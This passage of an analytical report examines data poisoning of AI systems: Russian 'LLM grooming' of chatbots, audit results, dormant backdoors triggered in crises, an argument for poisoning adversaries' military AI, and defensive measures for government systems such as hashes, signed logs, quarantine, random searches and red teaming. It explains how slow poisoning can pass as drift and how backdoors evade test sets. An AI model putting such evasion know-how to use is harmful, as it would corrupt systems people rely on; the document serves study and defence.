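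Riddle reports that the sites have almost no genuine visitors or followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, therefore suspected that they were meant for software to read, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will repeat it. Its researchers described the motive only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

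Other evidence of Russian intent has since appeared. John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes propaganda in Moscow, said that his websites had "infected" about 35 per cent of the world's AI. UTS quotes the boast, but there is no sign that he measured this. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US, British and EU sanctions, are stronger evidence. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's report on them. The firm planned to build copies of Wikipedia and reference sites for AI developers to scrape. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans don't show that any model learned from the pages.

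### What the audits found

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published the most quoted audit in March 2025. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* gives some of its details. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the British think tank Demos. The two most recent tests are GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of the Latvian election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga.

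| Tester and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, asked about the network's false claims | 33% of answers repeated the claims; seven chatbots cited Pravda articles |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | 2 answers cited Pravda |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models, about claims by another Russian outfit under EU sanctions | About one in six supported the claims; 31% used them without naming the origin; 52% rebutted them |
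| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | 18,263 answers from four assistants about the Latvian election | 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian cited hostile-state sources; Pravda made up 1% of those citations |

The high rates come from questions on topics where GDI expected trouble, "data voids" that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news outlets barely cover. One was Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mistral once answered that Russia had taken the village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Both answers count as repeating the claim. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28 per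 cent of the time, or in about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. Mistral also answered the Volnoye question differently each of the eight times it was asked, so a test that asks only once is not very reliable.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found little sign of the Pravda network. Most of the hostile sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, the answers were generally factual, and the share of answers citing these sources didn't rise before the vote. The team attributes the citations more to how assistants choose sources, especially in Russian, than to coordinated interference. Results for the 2026 Swedish election support this explanation, since 20.9 per cent of the Russian-language answers also cited hostile-state sources.

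A shortage of other sources explains the Volnoye answers well, but not the Latvian results, where hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. NDR's test is weak evidence either way, because 2 citations in 30 queries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent.

Nobody has a good figure for how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. This figure comes from a chain of four estimates, starting with a survey on the use of chatbots for news and the relative popularity of Ukraine in Google searches. If each estimate were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be 16 times too high or too low.

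### Training data or live search?

A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually retrieved it while answering, rather than learned it in training. Web traffic also suggests this. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that Claude supplied nearly 10 per cent of the referrals to the News Pravda site in the last quarter of 2025, and those visitors must have followed links. The models almost certainly found the Volnoye claim by searching, because it dates from July 2026 and the answers refer to August.

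Such a case is not data poisoning by the definition used here, and it should be easier to correct. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only 1 of 34 matched answers, down from 30 without the list. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed. The sample was too small to show why, though other websites may have carried the same stories.

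To show that the network had altered a model's weights, testers would have to switch off web search and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's articles. None of these five results isolates that effect. The network has published so many articles that some have very probably reached training collections. Hershkovitz adds that investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. But a link doesn't include the article's text, and text can be in the training data without changing a model's answers.

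The 250-document experiment is a misleading guide to how little propaganda would be enough, although some accounts, including Centrum.cz's, cite it as one. The experiment relied on a rare trigger, whereas the Pravda network would have to change answers to common questions about Ukraine, which a great many genuine articles also cover.

### Who has a motive, and who has access?

Hershkovitz expects many kinds of attackers. A state might want to make an enemy's intelligence software unreliable, a criminal group might want a bank's fraud detector to pass its payments, and a company might want to damage a rival's product. Artists already use Nightshade, a tool that alters their pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong thing. Poisoning can be cheap enough for most of these attackers to afford.

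Access is a bigger obstacle. A hostile state has a strong motive to corrupt a targeting model but can't easily get at its training images, while an employee at a labelling company handles those images every day but usually has no reason to harm anyone. The greatest danger is an insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who would have both motive and access. Hershkovitz thinks such a person would plant small, long-lasting faults, whereas an employee with a grudge would be more likely to do conspicuous damage.

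A state also has simpler ways to deceive. Wooden decoy launchers drew cruise missiles in Ukraine, and their builders could see that they worked. Someone who poisons a training set may never find out whether anyone used the data. Poisoning is easier to justify when one attack could cause the same model to make many errors.

### Is the threat "no longer hypothetical"?

Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and supports this with four "real-world" cases, but two of them are research demonstrations. One is the study of Wikipedia snapshots and expired domains. The other is a 2018 experiment in which researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the predicted doses for three quarters of the patients by an average of 93 per cent, but only in the laboratory.

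Of the two remaining cases, Tay and Pravda, the first was a real attack on a system that learned from its users. On Pravda, Hershkovitz writes in his summary that the content "may later be scraped" into training data, but in his account of the case he writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". The audits support the more cautious version. He also attributes several recent incidents in public model repositories to state-aligned contractors, but the works he cites for this are mostly laboratory studies and surveys.

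His phrase is fair in the sense that people really do try to corrupt what AI systems learn and read, but it goes too far if readers take it to mean that someone has already poisoned a government system's training data. Agencies still have good reason to prepare, because attackers could use the methods demonstrated in the laboratory elsewhere.

### Poison that waits for a crisis

Hershkovitz is particularly worried about backdoors that lie dormant until a war or emergency. The trigger could be a pattern that an enemy paints on its vehicles only when it mobilises, or radio interference that occurs only in combat. Peacetime tests wouldn't include the signal, so the model would pass them and then fail when commanders relied on it most. The failure might look like drift, which would delay any response and let the attacker deny involvement, and Hershkovitz adds that a government can't deter an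 attack it doesn't know about.

The sleeper-agent experiments give this some support, but the waiting is doubtful. Suppose developers revise a model every 90 days, as they did with the 18th Airborne Corps' software, and a backdoor has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each revision. It would survive two years, or eight revisions, with a probability of

$$0.9^{8}\approx 0.43$$

After five years the figure would be about 12 per cent. The attacker also couldn't check whether the backdoor still worked without showing the trigger to the enemy's system, so a careful planner would hardly rely on it for an operation. But false records that stay in the agency's data store can plant the backdoor again each time developers retrain on them, so a dormant attack through the data could outlast many versions of the model.

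### Should the United States poison its rivals' data?

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for using data poisoning against adversaries' military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). The post, on a West Point website, gives his own views and not the Army's. He writes that China and Russia increasingly use AI for reconnaissance and targeting, so false training data could make their systems misidentify American vehicles. Even a suspicion of poisoning might push an enemy back to slower human judgement. He says the best way in would be through an engineer inside the adversary's programme, but admits that this is also the hardest and riskiest.

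Conti would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Intelligence agencies could lead the operation with technical support from the Pentagon, and it could begin in peacetime.

The most serious objection is that poisoning could harm civilians. An operation meant to hide American tanks could teach a model to confuse vehicles in general. The TNO experiment gives some reason for concern, because its poisoned detectors also mistook objects in clean images for military trucks. In a working weapon, such a mistake could put a civilian car on a target list. Conti proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That would be safer than general sabotage, but laboratory backdoors have often responded to inputs that merely resembled the trigger.

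Poisoned data can also spread beyond its target. Homeland Security News Wire warns that poisoning meant only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses and civilian harm, because militaries mix their own data with commercial and open sources. Poisoned images in a public collection could reach hospitals, carmakers and American agencies. Conti acknowledges that the United States is especially exposed because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data, and that rivals are developing the same methods. He doesn't explain how an operation would avoid contaminating shared data, other than by choosing its targets carefully.

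The law of armed conflict requires armies to direct attacks only at military objectives (distinction) and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality). Conti accepts that these rules don't bind covert operations in peacetime, but wants planners to follow them as policy, along with the principle of military necessity. He would corrupt a model that recognises military vehicles, for example, and leave civilian systems alone. Proportionality is much harder to apply, because planners would have to estimate the harm from a model that somebody else will retrain, adapt and perhaps use for another purpose years later.

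Whether poisoning counts as an attack is also debatable. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence, and changing a label isn't violent in itself. The case for calling it an attack is stronger if the planners expect it to make a missile hit the wrong place, even though the enemy fires the missile and has its own duty to check the target. Approval under Title 50 settles only whether the operation is legal under American law. Conti doesn't discuss whether secretly altering another country's data in peacetime would violate its sovereignty.

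Escalation is a further risk. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, examined five scenarios and concluded that states could miscalculate because attacks are hard to tell from ordinary malfunctions. It also warns that conventional and nuclear forces share some command systems, so an attack on one could accidentally affect the other. These judgements are based on scenarios, but the mechanism is plausible. A government whose warning software fails in a crisis, and which knows that its rival favours poisoning, may assume sabotage when the real cause is bad weather. RAND recommends that rivals agree on communication channels and make their red lines clear beforehand.

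Conti acknowledges that if a poisoned system killed civilians, the country that owned it could blame the United States, and the programme's secrecy would make the accusation hard to rebut. He thinks protecting American troops justifies the risk, provided there is strict oversight. His argument is weakest on whether poisoning would work. He concedes that it may only make errors more likely, and that an enemy may keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroys things. The United States would then have made a dangerous weapon less accurate without taking it out of use.

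## What does "secure by design" mean for a government AI system?

An agency that can't tell whether anyone has poisoned its data has to build its systems assuming that someone will try. Officials call this approach "secure by design". The maker is responsible for protecting the system and builds that protection in from the first plans instead of adding it later. The idea comes from ordinary software and is harder to apply to a system that learns from its own users.

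### From software to AI

"Secure by design" is now part of government policy largely because of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency. CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023) announced guidance that CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries wrote for software makers. CISA's main complaint, which it took from the US national cybersecurity strategy, was that ordinary users carry too much of the burden of defending themselves.

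On its *Secure by Design* page, CISA asks technology makers to treat customers' security as a core business requirement and to include protections such as activity logs at no extra charge. The guidance's three principles are that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about problems, and have senior managers lead the work. In October 2023, CISA and its partners extended the guidance to makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023).

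Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA, that AI is a type of software, so the same duties apply from first idea to retirement. This is true, but a trained model gets its rules from data rather than from programmers. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from 17 other countries in November 2023, tells developers to check user feedback and other new data before a model learns from it, because "training data defines system behaviour". Each retraining is therefore a new release of the product, even if the code hasn't changed.

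It is also less clear who the maker is. In the simplest arrangement that NCSC and its partners describe, a provider prepares the data and builds the system, and a user supplies inputs and receives outputs. A border scanner that learns from searches doesn't fit. A contractor trains the model, but the agency supplies the images, and its officers' findings become the labels. The agency is therefore both the customer and one of the makers, and can't leave security to the contractor.

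### Two guides to protecting the data

The May 2025 sheet from NSA and its partners, the source of the advice to outnumber poisoned records, covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. It contains ten recommended practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign trusted versions of the data digitally.
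4. Process data on trusted computers.
5. Classify data and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy.
9. Erase old drives securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The first three provide most of the protection against poisoning. Encryption, privacy techniques and secure erasure mainly prevent leaks. The sheet is written mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. This returns to customers much of the burden that CISA wanted to move to makers.

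The second guide covers supply chains. The Australian government's cyber security centre first published it in October 2025 (ASD's ACSC, 2025). An expanded version followed in March 2026, with co-signers from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy published by New Zealand's cyber agency (NCSC-NZ), divides an AI system into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For most risks, it suggests a question to ask suppliers, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with the training data.

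According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a list of the changes, the March version added advice to quarantine and test incoming data, and to test whether models perform as expected. These additions are useful because the 2025 sheet gives more advice on keeping good data unchanged than on handling data that may already be bad when it arrives.

In the 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ and the other agencies write that joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". They link this to guidance on AI data security, apparently the 2025 sheet, which says in general terms that attackers poison data but doesn't name a victim. The claim may be right, but it isn't evidence that a government system has been poisoned.

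### Hashes, signatures and logs

Both guides recommend hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. A small example shows what these can do. Suppose a border agency writes each search result as a four-digit number. The first three digits identify the scan, and the last is 1 if officers found contraband and 0 if they didn't. The agency gives each entry in its log a code, calculated from the record $r_i$ and the code of the entry before it:

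$$h_i=(7h_{i-1}+13r_i)\bmod 1000,\qquad h_0=0$$

"Mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits. Officers found contraband in scan 522 and nothing in scans 521 and 523. Later, someone changed the record of scan 522 to hide the find.

| Entry | Original record | Original code | Record after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5210 | 730 | 5210 | 730 |
| 2 | 5221 | 983 | 5220 | 970 |
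| 3 | 5230 | 871 | 5230 | 780 |

The change alters the code for entry 2, which in turn alters the code for entry 3, because each code depends on the one before it. Even in a log with a million entries, an auditor could detect a change to an earlier entry by comparing only the last code with a trusted copy.

The code in this example is a toy hash with only 1,000 possible values, so an attacker could easily find a false record that gives the right code. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value.

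An insider with control of the whole log could change entry 2 and then recalculate every later code, leaving a log that looks consistent. The agency can detect this by sending the latest code to a separate office as each entry arrives. The insider's log would then end in 780, while the other office would have 871 on file. This check makes the log "append-only" in practice, meaning that people can add entries but can't change old ones without someone being able to notice.

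A hash shows that a record has changed, but not who wrote it. The officer signs the record with a secret key to show who wrote it, as a developer signs a model's weights. NSA and its partners want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it.

None of these safeguards makes a record true. If a bribed officer had originally entered 5220, the codes 970 and 780 would have been correct. The signature would be valid, the log would be intact, and the model would learn that a load of contraband was an empty truck. A signature on a false record proves only whose key someone used to sign it, but investigators can still use it to decide whose other records to examine.

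### A cargo scanner that learns from its officers

The guides list measures, which are easier to judge when applied to one working system. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a border agency uses a model to mark suspicious areas on X-rays of trucks. Its scanners produce 30,000 images every quarter. Officers open 1,500 of the trucks and record what they find, and a contractor uses the findings to retrain the model.

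Nobody opened 28,500 of the 30,000 trucks, so their scans have no reliable label. The contractor might want to label them all as free of contraband, which would provide 20 times as much training data. But some may have carried contraband that nobody found, so a cautious agency would train only on scans of trucks that officers opened.

It would also record which machine took each scan, when, and who searched the truck. NSA and its partners treat missing information like this as a security risk in itself. If the contractor starts from a model trained on public photographs, the agency should ask whether the photo collection came with hashes, since someone may have replaced pictures at expired web addresses.

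The next step is to sign the data. The 2025 sheet recommends signing a dataset when it arrives, but it would be safer here for each scanner to sign its own images. If the cloud store signs them on arrival, an image altered on the way there will still get a valid signature. When staff later crop or resize an image, the sheet calls for adding an entry that documents the change and leaving the original in place. Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, NSA and its partners advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

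New scans then go into quarantine, an isolated system where automated tests look for malicious code, signs of poisoning and hidden watermarks. The data filters have the limits described earlier, but quarantine also gives staff time to find wrong labels. If the agency holds each batch for 30 days, police may find drugs inland in a truck that an officer had recorded as empty, and staff can correct the scan's label before training the model on it.

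More than one person should label each scan. In the imaginary agency, the officer who opened the truck records the contents, and an analyst at another site marks the image without seeing the officer's record. A third person settles disagreements. If the analyst marks a package in a truck recorded as empty, the officer may have lied or made a mistake. But if the drugs don't show up on the X-ray, the analyst will agree with the false record. A second officer at the search, or photographs of the open trailer, would be better evidence.

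The current model can also help, because the contractor trained it before the new records arrived. The agency can run it on the new scans and review those where it marks a package but the officer recorded none. This would catch crude false labels with little effort, but it would miss packages the current model can't detect and poisoned scans with correct labels.

### The test set and the approval gate

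The agency needs a test set that neither the contractor nor the labellers can access. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that any comparison is invalid if an attacker has poisoned the reference data as well. A good source would be test trucks that the agency's own staff load with dummy packages, so that the right answer doesn't depend on an officer's report. NSA and its partners add that the data for training, development and final evaluation must not overlap. The agency would therefore need to keep all scans of one truck in the same set, since two of them may be almost identical.

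A test set also goes out of date as trucks and cargoes change, but every addition is another chance to corrupt it. The agency could keep the old part fixed, add a new part each year, and report the results for each separately. If a model did well on one and badly on the other, the agency could then investigate the gap, which an average would hide.

A retrained model shouldn't go into service automatically. NSA and its partners say that verification and validation are necessary every time new data or user feedback enters a model. The 2026 guidance adds a registry of the versions the organisation has tested and approved. At the imaginary agency, one official would sign for the data and another, from a different office, for the test results. They would check the total score and the results for each scanner, route and type of cargo. They would also review scans that the old model flagged and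 the new one cleared, since a smuggler would want those errors.

The approval gate prevents an attacker who can add data from also putting the resulting model into service without officials reviewing it. A backdoor would still get through if its trigger were missing from the test set, because the officials would see good results and sign off.

### Monitoring, rollback and manual inspection

Once the new model is in service, the agency has to find out what it misses. Officers mostly open the trucks that the model flags, so their findings show how many alarms were false but provide little information about the trucks that passed. The agency can fill this gap by opening some trucks at random, whether or not the model flags them.

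Suppose a backdoor lets 50 loaded trucks through in a quarter, and officers search 1 per cent of all trucks at random. The chance that they find at least one of the 50 is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$$

Over a year with 200 such trucks, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. Searching 2 per cent at random would find at least one truck in the first quarter about 64 per cent of the time. These figures assume that a search always finds the load and that smugglers can't predict which trucks will be searched. Random searches have a major advantage over most checks on the model because the agency doesn't need to know the trigger, but they are weak against a smuggler who uses the backdoor only once.

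If a search finds a load that the model should have flagged, the agency needs an earlier version of the model to return to. NCSC and its partners ask organisations to be able to restore a "known good state". The registry holds the old weights, and the log lists the records each version was trained on. The agency should practise switching back, because an old model may not run on software that staff have since updated.

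The older model might contain the same backdoor, so the last resort is for officers to read the images themselves. The imaginary agency scans about 330 trucks a day. If an officer needs two minutes for each image with the model's help and five without it, the work rises from 11 hours a day to 27.5. The agency must find more staff, scan fewer trucks or accept longer queues. It also has to decide in advance who may switch the model off, and have officers occasionally work without it so that they can still read the images unaided in an emergency.

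The controls in this system prove different things, and each leaves some attacks untouched.

| Control | What it proves | Attack it stops or limits | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone took the hash | Swapping an image later | Data that was false from the start |
| Digital signature | Someone with the key approved this exact record | Records from outsiders without a key | A dishonest officer or a stolen key |
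| Append-only log | Earlier entries are still as they were | An insider who rewrites old records | False entries made openly |
| Quarantine and testing | The batch passed known checks | Malicious code, crude poisoning | Poison that resembles normal data |
| Two separate labellers | Two people gave the same answer | One dishonest labeller | Collusion, clean-label poisoning |
| Protected test set | The model does well on these cases | A general loss of accuracy | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the set |
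| Approval gate | Named officials accepted the evidence | Unnoticed release of a retrained model | Faults that no test revealed |
| Random searches | Roughly how often the model misses loads | Repeated use of a backdoor | A single use |
| Rollback and manual inspection | Nothing about the data | Further harm after discovery | Attacks that nobody has noticed |

The best protections against the bribed officer are the second labeller and the random searches, which both involve another person looking at the truck or its image. The cryptographic controls are cheaper and more certain, but they address a narrower problem.

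### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

Monitoring will sometimes show that the model has become worse, and the agency then has to decide whether to treat this as a maintenance problem or an attack. In the 2025 sheet, NSA and its partners write that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want quick and large effects.

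The sheet's own examples don't fit the rule well. It lists a switch from miles to kilometres in some data as a cause of drift, but that would change the numbers overnight. A new scanner at the border would change the images just as suddenly.

An attacker can also poison the data slowly. If the attacker had added the 25 false records that moved the threshold in the one-measurement vehicle classifier in batches of five, one before each of five retraining rounds, accuracy would have fallen from 97.7 per cent to 97.5, 97.0, 96.2, 95.2 and finally 94.1. No round would have lowered accuracy by more than about 1.2 points, so under the rule the decline would look like drift, whereas adding all 25 records at once would look like an attack. The model would still end up missing five times as many launchers as before.

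A targeted attack may not noticeably change a model's measured accuracy. Suppose the cargo model wrongly clears 50 trucks from one haulage company, or 0.17 per cent of the quarter's scans. If the agency estimates an accuracy of about 97 per cent from 1,500 searched trucks, chance alone will typically move the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the agency would not be able to detect the 50 errors from that estimate.

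The rule about speed works even less well against a backdoor, because the model's results on ordinary inputs stay the same until someone uses the trigger. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe backdoors this way and write that unexpected results can indicate either poisoning or drift, but they don't repeat the rule.

Even for crude attacks, the rule doesn't account for how rare attacks may be. Suppose innocent causes, such as new equipment and holiday traffic, produce ten sudden changes a year, and an attack produces one every ten years. Then only 1 sudden change in 101 is an attack. A sudden change can justify more suspicion than before even when its cause is most likely innocent.

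The agency would do better to look for the source of the change by running the old and new models on the same recent scans. If both do badly, the inputs have probably changed, through drift or because smugglers have learned to fool the model. If only the new one does badly, the fault probably entered with the latest training, and the agency can use the log to find which records to examine. Splitting the errors by scanner, officer and supplier narrows the search further, because a new type of truck should affect every officer's records, while a bribe should affect only those of the officer who took it. This comparison can't find a dormant backdoor either, but it doesn't rely on the assumption that a slow decline is harmless.

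### Red teams and the SABER programme

An agency can test its controls by attacking them itself. For the cargo system, a red team could put 50 marked false records into a copy of the data pipeline and count how many reach the training set. If quarantine catches 30 and the second labeller catches 15 of the rest, five get through, and the agency knows which stage to improve. If the controls catch all 50, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and a real attacker might use records the red team didn't think of.

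The most ambitious public effort of this kind on military systems is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have tested poisoning and similar attacks only in simulations or under well-controlled conditions, so the risks to AI systems on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown".

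In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that testing has been "overly focused on the model". The model is only one of eight points of attack that Bastian (2025) marked along a typical pipeline in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. An enemy could also arrange the surroundings so that sensors collect misleading training data, corrupt the link between a sensor and the database, or break into the database itself. Other points include the live sensor feed and an object carrying a backdoor trigger. DARPA is especially interested in combined attacks, such as a cyberattack together with a physical disguise.

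The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving off-road vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) identifies the vehicle as RACER, an earlier DARPA project, which uses cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The red team has to consider several sensors, and DARPA will vary how much information the team gets about each system. Varying the information should show how much secrecy protects a system, which laboratory studies with full access to the model can't show.

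Bastian proposed to score the red team with

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a common scale, and the $\theta$ values are weights that add up to 1. A vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h and manages 8 under attack has $P=0.4$. With $T=0.5$, $C=0.3$ and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the denominator is 0.4 and $R$ is 2.5. The goal is for $R$ to be 40 per cent higher by the end of each exercise than it was in the first experiment. If the first experiment gave 2.5, the target would be 3.5.

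This measures the red team's progress, not the vehicle's safety. The team could reach 3.5 by preparing the same attack faster and with fewer resources, without slowing the vehicle any further. A commander would learn more from $P$ itself and what the enemy would need to know to achieve it.

The exercises may also reveal more about evasion than about poisoning. They use existing systems, and a red team can test poisoning only if it gets false records into the training data and someone retrains the model. Bastian's diagram includes such attacks, but the main task in both exercises is to degrade the system's perception while it operates.

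No results from either exercise seem to be public as of October 2026. Some of the contracts are recent. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Bastian's slides also mark part of the programme as classified, so the most useful findings may never be published.

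In January 2026 DARPA declared its RACER autonomous vehicle software ready for transition to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). On the public record, the developers finished their work before the red team had reported, which is the reverse of the order that secure by design calls for. DARPA may know more from internal tests than it has published.

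### What these protections cost

NCSC and its partners acknowledge that secure by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it avoids expensive redesigns later. The approach also has some drawbacks for the mission.

The most obvious drawback is delay. If quarantine takes 30 days and labelling, testing and approval take another 15, smugglers can use a new method for at least six weeks before the model is updated to detect it. The developers who revised the 18th Airborne Corps' software every 90 days would lose half of each cycle if they had to do these steps one after another. An agency could shorten the wait for urgent changes, but an attacker would then try to make false data look urgent.

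Stricter rules also leave less data. The imaginary agency uses only scans of trucks that officers opened as labelled examples, which excludes 95 per cent of its scans. NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it, and suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That test is reasonable for pictures of cars, but a rare missile launcher may appear on only two or three sites, so the test would remove some of the images that a defence agency needs most. A false pair may also pass the test if many sites copied it from the same source.

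Some controls need more computing power. The 2026 guidance suggests training several models on different data and investigating when one disagrees with the others, but NCSC-NZ and its partners say this may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

Classified networks keep many attackers out, but they make an AI system harder to check. Fewer people have the clearance to label or test the data, and staff must bring in new scanning tools and security updates through controlled transfers. NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the border agency added secret intelligence reports to its cargo data, many of the officers at the crossing might not be allowed to see the result. The agency would probably do better to keep a separate model for the secret material.

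Suppliers who won't disclose their training data are perhaps the hardest problem. The 2026 guidance recommends asking for an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, including the sources of its training data. The 2025 sheet recommends a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it honestly. NSA and its partners say suppliers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works, but concede that filtering web-scale data is still done on a best-effort basis.

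An agency can ask its supplier for better evidence, but its contracts and the law determine whether it can insist. If the supplier refuses, the agency can still limit what the model does. For example, a closed language model could summarise cargo manifests for an officer who has the originals at hand, while a smaller model, trained on the agency's own signed and checked scans, flags trucks to search.

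## What do laws, contracts and auditors require so far?

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers that cover risks including data poisoning. As of November 2026 no such rule seems to be in force, so an agency that wants evidence of clean data still has to negotiate for it.

A statute binds the department it addresses, and a department's instructions bind its own staff. A private supplier normally has to follow such rules only when they appear in a regulation that applies to it or in a contract it has signed. The joint guidance from NSA, NCSC-NZ and their partners is not binding, although a buyer could copy parts of it into a contract.

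### Three sections of the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections matter most for AI security.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, review its own practices and report to Congress | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | Not named |
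| 1513 | Write a security framework for the AI it buys and make contractors follow it | None for the framework; progress update by 16 June 2026 | Named as a supply-chain risk |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models, write a standard assessment framework and assess major systems | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | No specific mention in published summaries |

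*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists threats that the policy must address, including model tampering, model theft, prompt injection, jailbreaks and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. Most of these target finished models. Poisoning could count as one of the listed "supply chain attacks", and the section also calls for testing and auditing to protect systems against corruption. But a policy could address every listed threat and still include very little about training data.

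The phrase "data poisoning" appears in section 1513. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm WilmerHale, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both place it in section 1512. The difference matters because section 1512 sets a deadline for its policy, while section 1513 sets none for its framework.

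*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the stronger of the two on data because its definition of the technology to protect includes "data used in the development of such system", as well as code and weights. The framework must also cover insider threats, monitoring and incident reporting. It must prioritize the most capable AI systems, with the strictest requirements matching those for national security systems. But a system's capability is a poor measure of the danger from poisoning, since even a small vehicle classifier can cause a missile strike. The section partly corrects for this because it also calls for security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could do.

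Section 1533 concerns the testing of models more generally. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), explains that the framework must cover performance, development documents, testing and security, but that Congress set no minimum standards. The duty to assess applies only to systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes undeployed research systems. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users, but a model that 400 analysts use to pick targets would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the exclusions may exempt some of the most powerful systems.

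The timetable is also slow. Developers revised the 18th Airborne Corps' software every 90 days, and at that rate they could release eight versions between the signing of the act and the deadline for assessments. A good assessment of one version is weak evidence about the data added for the next.

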